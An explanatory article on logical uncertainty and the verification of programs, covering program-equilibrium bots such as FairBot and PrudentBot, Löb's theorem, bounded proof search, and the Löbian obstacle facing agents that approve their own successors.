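# Logical uncertainty and the verification of agents without theorem proving

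## Reading a program without knowing what it will do

Logical uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that follows from what one knows. The standard example is a computer program whose output someone can't predict, even though they have the full source code and understand every line. The subject draws on mathematical logic, probability theory and game theory. It matters most when programs deal with other programs whose code they can read, and when an agent considers replacing itself with a changed version. Statisticians and logicians have studied how to assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements since at least the 1950s. Researchers working on both situations have also used formal proofs, simulation and tests.

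Suppose an agent is about to play a game against a program whose code fits on a page. The program applies a quick arithmetical check to each of 2^80 numbered cases. If any case passes (a hit), the program defects; otherwise it cooperates. The agent can run only 2^40 steps, roughly a trillion, and the full search takes about a trillion times as many. The agent can read all of the code, and the code uses no random numbers. Whether there is a hit is already settled, just as it is settled whether 91 is prime, but the agent still does not know which action the program will take.

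Not knowing what a program will do is different from not knowing which program the opponent runs. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, illustrates the difference with a box that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. An observer may be unsure where the ball will come out because they don't know which contraption is in the box, or because they have the complete blueprint but the contraption is too complicated to follow. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a rough way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, which is to ask whether thinking alone could help. Thinking can't reveal how an unseen coin landed, but it can settle whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is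 even, because the digit can be calculated without observing anything new.

### Why standard probability theory has no room for this

Probability theory handles the coin well but fails with the digit because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner who entertains a hypothesis already knows everything that follows from it. The assumption enters through the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In the game above, the same rule forces the probability of cooperation to be exactly 1 or exactly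 0, so an agent cannot answer "70%" without breaking the rule.

Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, considers a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory of personal probability, the person would need to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

One argument for demanding omniscience is that reasoners without it will accept bets they are sure to lose. Someone who gives a mathematical truth a probability of 0.7 should be happy to sell, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Since it is true, the seller is certain to lose 25 cents, and accepting a sure loss is usually taken as a sign of irrational beliefs. The best reply is that the loss is certain only to someone who has done the calculation. As far as the seller knows, the statement might still be false,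 and a rule of rationality that ignores what the reasoner knows amounts to a rule that one should always be right.

Keeping the omniscient reasoner as an ideal for real agents to approximate helps less than it first seems. Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent if it respects every logical relation between sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) observes that Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove the output of any computation that eventually stops. A coherent assignment over its sentences must therefore give that output probability 1, even when the computation is the search through 2^80 cases. Some algorithms converge to coherent probabilities in the limit, but convergence guarantees little about their values when the agent has to act.

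Requiring probability 1 for every arithmetical truth, provable or not, raises a further problem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that, under the usual axioms, no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function, so no program can compute one. If a formula could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When they weaken the requirement to rest on provability instead of truth, some functions that meet it are definable, but no program can compute any of them, however much time and memory it has.

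### Three ways of failing to verify

People who call a program unverifiable can mean quite different things by it, and more computing power helps with only some of them.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their code looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has such a property. "Cooperates with me" is a property of this kind, so any checker for cooperation must sometimes answer wrongly, answer "unknown", or fail to answer.

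The theorem does not forbid proofs about particular programs, and people can prove a great deal about them. For example, the Busy Beaver problem asks for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) with *n* states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. No program computes the answer for every *n*, but *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that for five states it is 47,176,870. The proof, written in the proof-checking software Coq, enumerates 181,385,789 machines and settles whether each one halts. A companion paper, *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), describes tools from an earlier stage of the project. Each tool recognises one type of endless behaviour and returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Such tools are possible because they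 are allowed to answer UNKNOWN. An agent in a game can do the same, though it then needs a policy for the unknowns.

Some individual questions about what a program will do have no proof either way. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that it is easy to write two agents, as formulas of arithmetic, for which the axioms prove neither cooperation nor defection. Programs that always stop don't have this problem, because a full record of the run amounts to a proof of the output.

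*A method exists but takes too much computation.* The search through 2^80 cases is an example. The agent could learn the answer by running the code, but at a billion cases a second it would use up its budget of 2^40 cases in about 18 minutes, and the full search would take some 38 million years. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle here, since a fast enough machine would remove the difficulty. Running the opponent's code raises another problem when the opponent also reads code. If each program simulates the other before acting, neither ever acts.

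*A proof exists but nobody has found it.* Suppose there is a hit, at some case with a 24-digit number. That number is a very short proof that the opponent defects, because anyone who has it can check that one case. An agent without it may search for the rest of its budget and miss it. If there is no hit, there may still be a short proof, perhaps a page of number theory showing that no number could pass the check, or there may be nothing much shorter than the full search. The agent generally cannot tell in advance which is true. A hint may help more than a faster machine. An opponent that wants the agent's trust could supply the proof along with its code, since checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one.

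### The box notation

For a sentence φ, such as "the opponent cooperates", logicians write □φ for the sentence "there exists a proof of φ" from a fixed set of axioms, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA). Gödel's method of coding proofs as numbers makes □φ itself a statement of arithmetic, so it can appear inside other proofs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, stresses that □φ differs from PA ⊢ φ, which is a claim made from outside the system that PA proves φ.

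Real agents have limited time and memory, so a bounded version of □ is often more useful. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters". If the opponent above cooperates, then φ and □φ are both true, but □ₖφ may be false for every *k* small enough that the agent could write out a proof of that length. Even where □ₖφ is true, the agent has to find the proof among an enormous number of strings of up to *k* characters.

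The formula ¬□φ ("there is no proof that the opponent cooperates") is easily confused with the much stronger □¬φ ("there is a proof that it does not"). A theory can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves, even though the step from □φ to φ looks like mere trust in one's own axioms. This result, Löb's theorem, helps cooperation but obstructs self-trust.

### Two tasks: an opponent and a successor

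In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Critch gives the game the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gains a player one point and takes two from the opponent, whatever the opponent does. If the players meet once and know nothing about each other's reasoning, both defect and get one point each, when they could have had two by cooperating.

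In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Reading the code changes the incentives because the opponent's action can now depend on what the player submitted. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* if the player submits a program that cooperates, and with probability *q* if the player submits one that defects. Cooperating then earns 2*p* on average, and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Cooperating earns more only if *p* − *q* is greater than one half.

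By this reckoning the opponent with the 2^80 search poses no real dilemma, since its move doesn't depend on the code it faces. *p* and *q* are equal, and the player should defect whatever the search would turn up. A slightly different opponent defects against any program that defects, and runs its search only against one that cooperates. Now *q* is 0, *p* is the probability that there is no hit, and the right choice depends on whether *p* exceeds one half, so the player has to assign a reasonable probability to a mathematical fact it cannot compute.

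A more cautious player may insist on an unexploitable program, one that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. That requirement rules out gambling on *p* and makes proof attractive. The drawback is mutual defection with opponents that would have cooperated but whose cooperation the program could not prove.

The other task is the choice of a successor, the agent that an agent builds or turns itself into. The agent can design its successor with verification in mind, whereas it has to take an opponent's code as submitted. But an agent usually builds a successor to find better actions than it could find itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a parent which could check in advance what its successor would do in every situation would already know those actions, so the successor would be no smarter. They compare a military drone, which existing verification techniques could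 show to obey certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Nobody can list the general's decisions beforehand, so the decision to approve it has to rest on something more abstract.

The balance of power between an agent and its successor is also odd. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, the first agent holds all the power because it decides what to build, and the successor holds all the power because it is much more intelligent. An agent that makes an error in the program game loses a couple of points, but an error about a successor may persist because the flawed successor goes on to choose the next one.

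### What a proof certifies, and what a test or a probability certifies instead

A formal proof that a program never does X covers every input, including inputs that nobody has thought of, which no amount of testing can do. The guarantee holds only if the axioms don't prove falsehoods, which Barasz and colleagues assume about Peano Arithmetic when they call their agents unexploitable. The theorem must also express what its user cares about. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician wanted.

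The condition that seems most likely to fail in practice is that the mathematical model of the machine is correct. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was used to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have included the radio, so a valid proof about the simulation would not have applied to the real circuit. Software has the same problem. An agent may know its source code perfectly but its hardware imperfectly, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit that every proof assumed would stay the same.

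Passing a test shows how a program behaves only on the inputs tried. Any conclusion about other inputs relies on inferring that they are similar. Suppose the agent spends its 2^40 steps on randomly drawn cases of the opponent's search and finds no hit. Using ordinary statistics, it can then conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three cases in 2^40 are hits. Among 2^80 cases, that still allows more than three trillion hits, and a single one makes the opponent defect. Non-random samples are weaker evidence. Levine describes a tool that passes on held-out examples only because they reuse the forms and substitutions in its training set.

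A probability gives less assurance about any one program than a proof does, but it is available when no proof is. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements a reasoner gives 80% turn out to be true. For example, a reasoner with no shortcut for computing a remote digit of π can give each possible value a probability of 10% and be right about 10% of the time. An agent whose proof search fails within its budget still has to act on some degree of confidence. Logical inductors, algorithms that price mathematical sentences as if they were shares, are one attempt to supply it. But calibration applies to a whole class of statements, and an opponent's author may choose a program knowing the agent's methods. If an agent cooperates whenever it is more than 80% confident that its opponent will cooperate, the author has a reason to look for a program that the agent wrongly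 expects to cooperate.

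## Cooperation by proof, 2004 to 2019

The easiest opponent for a program to predict is a copy of itself. J. V. Howard (1988) and R. Preston McAfee each described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz used the same program in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which introduced the term in its title. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot. It needs access to its own source code, which it can get through quining, a standard programming technique.

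A pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Each player gets two points, and a player who submitted any other program would face a defecting opponent and get at most one. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program earns more than one point against an opponent that always defects.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with itself. But suppose, as Critch does, that one player adds a comment to the file. The comment does not change what the program does, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player loses a point. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. A player could add a list of approved variants, but the list would cover only the programs the player had thought of.

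### Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves no falsehoods, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, and neither has an instruction to cooperate first. Critch says that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer right with a valid argument. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% expected the proof searches to end without finding a proof and the programs to defect.

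The agents cooperate because of Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, by which PA proves φ if it proves □φ → φ. Critch illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If PA could prove even the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, and if the hypothesis were false, PA would have proved a false statement. When φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also produces the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent tries to approve a successor by proof.

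The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □. First, if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, PA can combine □(φ → ψ) with □φ to get □ψ. Third, PA proves □φ → □□φ. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence Ψ, constructed using Gödel's methods, that in effect means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ), by the choice of Ψ.
2. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
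3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by the third fact.
5. □Ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, the assumption of the theorem.
7. □Ψ → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. Ψ, because line 7 is exactly what Ψ says.
9. □Ψ, from line 8 and the first fact.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 6, so the earlier lines hold for any φ. The self-reference replaces the endless "it proves that the other proves that it proves" that most people expect.

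### Two FairBots, line by line

FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ are two separately written programs. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves the following lines, where ∧ means "and".

1. □A → B and □B → A. This is just what the two programs' code does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
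4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for, and they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the two programs' rules, but FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation, so a proof that both defect would have no effect.

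The argument depends only on what the programs do, so differences in comments or programming language no longer matter. The two FairBots can also search for proofs in different formal systems. If one uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems prove everything that PA proves.

No program can get three points from FairBot₁, even by changing its answer at the last moment. Critch imagines FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ on computers in separate rooms, printing their answers simultaneously. Because what FairBot₂ prints has no effect on what FairBot₁ prints, printing "defect" seems to gain FairBot₂ a point. But a program that did this would have different source code, and FairBot₁, having read that code, would find no proof of cooperation.

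### PrudentBot's second check

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could defect and get three points instead of two. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to take the extra point, cooperates only if two checks succeed:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

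CooperateBot passes the first check but fails the second, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both, though it would fail the second without the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Ruling that out requires the extra axiom that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. Once the second check succeeds, PrudentBot follows the same rule as FairBot, and the five-line argument shows that the two cooperate. The same argument shows that two PrudentBots cooperate, but they would not if both checks used PA alone.

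To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, an agent must examine how its opponent treats a third party, in this case DefectBot. Suppose a program checks only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates, so the program cannot distinguish the two and must treat them alike.

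It isn't clear that one should want the extra point PrudentBot gains by defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend taking it by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. The argument seems right for viruses, but it is less persuasive when another player has submitted CooperateBot, because PrudentBot gains one point while that player loses two. PrudentBot also isn't the best reply to every program. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which does not. An opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code, so no program does best against all opponents.

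FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning their actions depend only on which statements about their opponents' actions are provable. A short program can work out how any two modal agents act against each other, and two of the researchers used one to check the paper's results. But the agents themselves search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run them.

### Proofs of limited length

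Critch's theorem, released in 2016 and published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, is about agents that always halt. FairBotₖ searches all proofs of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If *k* is too small for any relevant proof, FairBotₖ defects against everyone, including itself and CooperateBot.

The bounded theorem concerns a statement p(*k*) that depends on a number *k*, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". Suppose the proof system can show, for every *k*, that p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters. If f also grows fast enough, the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

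How fast f(*k*) must grow depends on how many characters it takes to prove things about proofs. Let E(*n*) be the number of characters needed to prove that a given sentence has a proof of at most *n* characters, when it does have one. Critch requires that, for every constant *c*, f(*k*) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(*c* log *k*). The logarithm comes from the length of *k* when written out, since a number around a million takes about 20 binary digits. In the bounded version of Löb's proof, a single argument establishes the self-referring sentence for all large *k* at once, and applying it to a particular *k* adds roughly log *k* characters. Proving within the limit that this proof exists then takes the number of characters given by E. Critch expects E to be roughly proportional to *n* in well-designed proof systems, in which case f(*k*) = *k* easily grows fast enough, but f(*k*)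 = 100 log *k* does not.

When FairBotₖ plays against itself, f(*k*) = *k*. If a proof of cooperation fits within *k* characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds and the two copies cooperate for every *k* above the threshold. Critch extends this result to pairs of different programs with different limits. He calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever a proof that its opponent cooperates fits within the agent's limit plus an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two fair agents cooperate once both limits are above a threshold that depends on the pair.

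The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value or address running time. In the code that Critch and colleagues give, the program tries strings of 100 possible characters in alphabetical order, and there are 10^100 such strings of length 50 alone. They answer that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. If the first string that both programs try is the right proof, the programs cooperate in a fraction of a second. This works if the designers know in advance what kind of opponent to expect. Critch and colleagues leave open whether FairBot, playing against itself, could find the proof by heuristic search on an ordinary computer, but they conjecture that it could. They also ask how much the code of the two players could differ before this stopped working, and offer no conjecture.

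### Cooperation that FairBot cannot prove

FairBotₖ treats "no proof found" the same way whether the opponent is a defector or a reliable cooperator with complicated code. It cannot act on a strong suspicion that the opponent will cooperate.

Opponents that cooperate because their own proof search has failed are particularly difficult for FairBotₖ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular other program, defects if it finds a proof, and otherwise cooperates. FairBotₖ isn't that other program, so the search fails and the opponent cooperates, whatever the limit. To verify this, FairBotₖ must prove that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within *k* characters.

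Duclaux and colleagues show with a small example that the failure of a proof search can't always be proved briefly. Their program searches up to *k* characters for a proof that it will defect when it meets itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So in a sound system the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of *k* characters or fewer shows that it defects. A short certificate that the search failed would provide such a proof, so no short certificate exists.

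FairBot gains when it defects against an unconditional cooperator that it cannot verify, getting three points while the cooperator gets none. It loses when the opponent would have cooperated only in return. Two FairBots whose limits are below the threshold, for example, get one point each instead of two. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that FairBot rewards programs that are cooperative and easy to verify, because this gives designers a reason to write them. But this only helps with opponents whose designers were able to make them easy to verify.

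Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version of FairBot. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. When *q* is 0.9, two such programs with large enough search limits both cooperate at least 80% of the time. However, *q* describes the programs' random choices. Each program still needs a complete proof about *q* and defects if it can't find one.

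### Cooperating by default

An obvious remedy is to reverse the default. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") searches for a proof, up to *k* characters long, that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues show that CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only when the opponent provably does too. However, opponents can exploit CUPOD. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that, but with a limit of a billion it finds the proof and defects.

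Two CUPODs both defect when the proof-length limit *k* is large, even though each cooperates by default. If there were a proof of at most *k* characters that both defect, each would find it and defect, so the statement "both defect" meets the condition of the bounded theorem and is provable. This is the FairBot argument with cooperation and defection exchanged. Once *k* is large enough, the outcome depends on which kind of proof triggers a response, and the default action no longer matters.

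Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between companies or governments. If two institutions cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, then revealing how they work could lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions adopt FairBot-like policies first. The comparison is an analogy, since the theorem applies only to reasoners that can represent and check one another's reasoning in detail.

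Critch and colleagues conjectured that when CUPOD and FairBot have the same large limit, CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects, which would leave CUPOD's player with nothing. They had no proof because, although the programs are near mirror images, the proof checker inside them might not treat the two actions symmetrically.

They also considered programs that prove conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot when the limits are large. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Both programs defect when DIMCID plays a copy of itself or CUPOD. They left the matchups of CUPOD with CIMCIC and of FairBot with DIMCID as open problems, and the bounded theorem doesn't obviously apply to either.

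### The machine-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues settled some of these questions in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months. Lean's checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Readers still have to trust ten definitions and an existing library of logic, because the checker can't verify that a definition captures its intended meaning.

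The outcome of FairBot against CUPOD can be settled using a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot can't be exploited, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every shared limit *k*, which makes CUPOD a definite example of a program that FairBot defects against even though it cooperates.

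They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which claimed that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. In logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the conditional, and DIMCID would then defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and for large *k* it defects against everybody.

| Matchup | Critch and colleagues | Duclaux and colleagues |
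|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Confirmed |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both defect | Confirmed |
| FairBot and CUPOD | Conjecture: FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates | Proved for every limit |
| FairBot and DIMCID | Open | Both defect |
| DIMCID and CooperateBot | Both cooperate | Refuted: DIMCID defects |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | Open | Still open |
| FairBot and a bounded PrudentBot | Asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists | It exists, but the outcome is open |

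The new results hold for this particular proof system, and except for FairBot against CUPOD, the outcomes in the table hold only for large enough limits. (The same project also includes experiments with programs that see only part of each other's code.)

The last two rows are open because of the same unsolved question about proof length. For any number *n*, the system can prove that no proof of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. The logicians Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof of this must grow at least as fast as some power of *n*, but nobody knows whether a length of about *n* is enough.

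PrudentBot's second check requires a proof that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues could use a stronger system for that check, but the bounded PrudentBot has to find the proof in the same system and within the same limit. If such proofs fit within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. If they don't, it defects against both, so it still gains the extra point from CooperateBot but loses the cooperation it was designed to keep.

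The size of the threshold is also unknown. Critch and colleagues assumed that E is proportional to *n*. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound, in which E grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the bounded theorem. Ignoring constants, *k* overtakes the 16th power of its logarithm only at about 2^108, and a proof of 2^108 characters would not fit on any computer. The real threshold may be far lower. Levine lists finding an explicit value for two FairBots as an open problem. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

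## Trusting a successor by proof, 2013 to 2015

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it hinders an agent that wants to approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They wanted agents that approve very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A property tiles if an agent that has it will choose only successors that have it too. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, who also worked on FairBot, helped refine the research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

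### Where the proof breaks down

The agent in the paper takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the agent controls a furnace and its goal, G, is that the furnace never exceeds 900 degrees. Its theory, T, consists of Peano Arithmetic and a description of the furnace. If the agent can't find an action that T proves will lead to G, it switches the furnace off, which T proves is safe.

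An engineer now offers the agent a successor that finds proofs much faster but has the same theory, goal and rule. Before handing over the furnace, the parent must prove that doing so leads to G. Let *b* stand for "the successor takes action *b*". The obvious proof goes as follows.

1. For every action, *b* → □(*b* → G). The successor's code guarantees this, because it acts only on proofs.
2. For every action, □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G). In other words, whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true.
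3. For every action, *b* → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, because the successor is certain to take some action.

The parent can't prove line 2. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) only for actions where it already proves *b* → G. So the parent can use this argument only if it has separately proved each of the successor's possible actions safe, which means doing the successor's work itself. The parent has no doubts about the successor's code, but it can't prove that its own theory, which it relies on for every other decision, is reliable when another agent uses it.

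The work on tiling started from the natural idea of letting an agent make any change to itself that comes with a proof of safety. This would exclude some changes that are safe but not provably so, which might be acceptable. But if the changed agent will also act on proofs, the proof of safety needs line 2.

### A chain of weaker theories

The parent could add the missing statement as an axiom, but whether this is safe depends on which theory the axiom is about. If a theory includes the axiom that everything it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem every statement is provable in it, including that running the furnace at full power for a week keeps it below 900 degrees. A theory can safely include the axiom that a weaker theory is reliable, as long as the weaker theory is in fact reliable.

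Let T₀ be the original theory. T₁ is T₀ with the extra axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ with the extra axioms that whatever T₁ proves is true. Three generations of furnace controllers could then run like this:

- The first controller uses T₂. It considers a successor that acts on proofs in T₁. Line 2 is now about T₁, and T₂ has it as an axiom, so the first controller hands over.
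- The second controller uses T₁. By the same argument it can hand over to a successor that uses T₀.
- The third controller uses T₀ and has no axiom about the reliability of T₀. It can't approve a copy of itself by this argument. It could approve a controller that uses only a restricted part of arithmetic.

Starting higher in the sequence only delays reaching T₀. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ and replaces itself once an hour gets there in about six weeks. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although the point of building successors was to improve on the parent.

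An agent that never builds a successor still faces this problem. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay that disputes how much the theorem matters, notes that the problem also affects an agent thinking about its own future behaviour. If the furnace controller plans at noon to keep making decisions at one o'clock, it is relying on a later agent that uses exactly the same theory.

### Keeping the chain going

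Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that technical methods can avoid the obstacle but only partly solve the underlying puzzle. One such method uses an endless chain of theories, each weaker than the one before. It relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. It also uses the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, in which each theory after PA adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. Let Sₙ be PA with the extra axiom "if ZFC contains a contradiction, and *x* is the number of the first proof of one, then PA+(*x* − *n*) is consistent."

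Each Sₙ can prove that the next theory, Sₙ₊₁, is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, then so is Sₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all the axioms of Sₙ₊₁. If ZFC contains a contradiction, then PA+(*x* − *n*) is consistent by the axiom of Sₙ, and since PA+(*x* − *n*) proves the axiom of Sₙ₊₁, Sₙ₊₁ is again consistent. Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC is consistent, in which case no such *x* exists and the countdown never begins.

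Consistency is enough for the furnace because if the temperature were going to exceed 900 degrees at some step, a calculation could show it, so a consistent theory could not also prove that this never happens. But an agent using this method has to base its trust in its successors on an irrelevant fact about set theory. The method also works only for goals that require something never to happen, because a consistent theory can prove that a button will eventually be pressed even if nobody ever presses it.

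Goals of that kind cause trouble for any agent that trusts its successors without limit. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button on some day, no matter which. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will do only what provably leads to someone pressing the button, so it can leave the job until then. Tuesday's version leaves it to Wednesday's for the same reason, and no one ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. It suggests that Löb's theorem is more than a technical nuisance, because an agent that could prove its successors reliable in every respect would have a valid argument for doing nothing.

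A second method, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa) for some whole number, but no axiom says which. If the theory proves a statement about κ, its axioms allow the agent to conclude that the same statement holds for κ − 1, provided that κ is greater than zero. The furnace controller now tries to prove that the temperature will stay below 900 degrees for the next κ steps. When it considers a successor, there are two cases:

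- If κ is 0, there are no steps to worry about.
- If κ is greater than 0, the successor's proofs guarantee safety for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The parent checks the handover itself, which makes κ steps in all.

The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next one by the same argument. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agents never discover anything about κ, and an agent of this type can always tile. So no agent finds after κ generations that it has used up the number and the chain must stop.

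People reasoning outside the theory can see that its theorems hold for every value of κ, so the furnace is safe for ever. The agent proves safety only for κ steps, and it doesn't know the value of κ. The method does prevent procrastination. An agent that must get the button pressed within κ days can't leave the job to its successor, because that plan fails when κ is 0, so it has to press the button itself. However, it also can't delegate this kind of task to a successor that would do it better.

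Under both methods, the agent accepts any action that provably meets its goal, even if a much better one is available. The discussion of parametric polymorphism also describes a "meliorizer", which looks for provable improvements on a fallback policy. A meliorizer does better than the furnace controller, but its policy may still be much worse than the best one. An agent that accepted only the best policy would have to find it first, which is impractical.

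### What the 2013 paper left open

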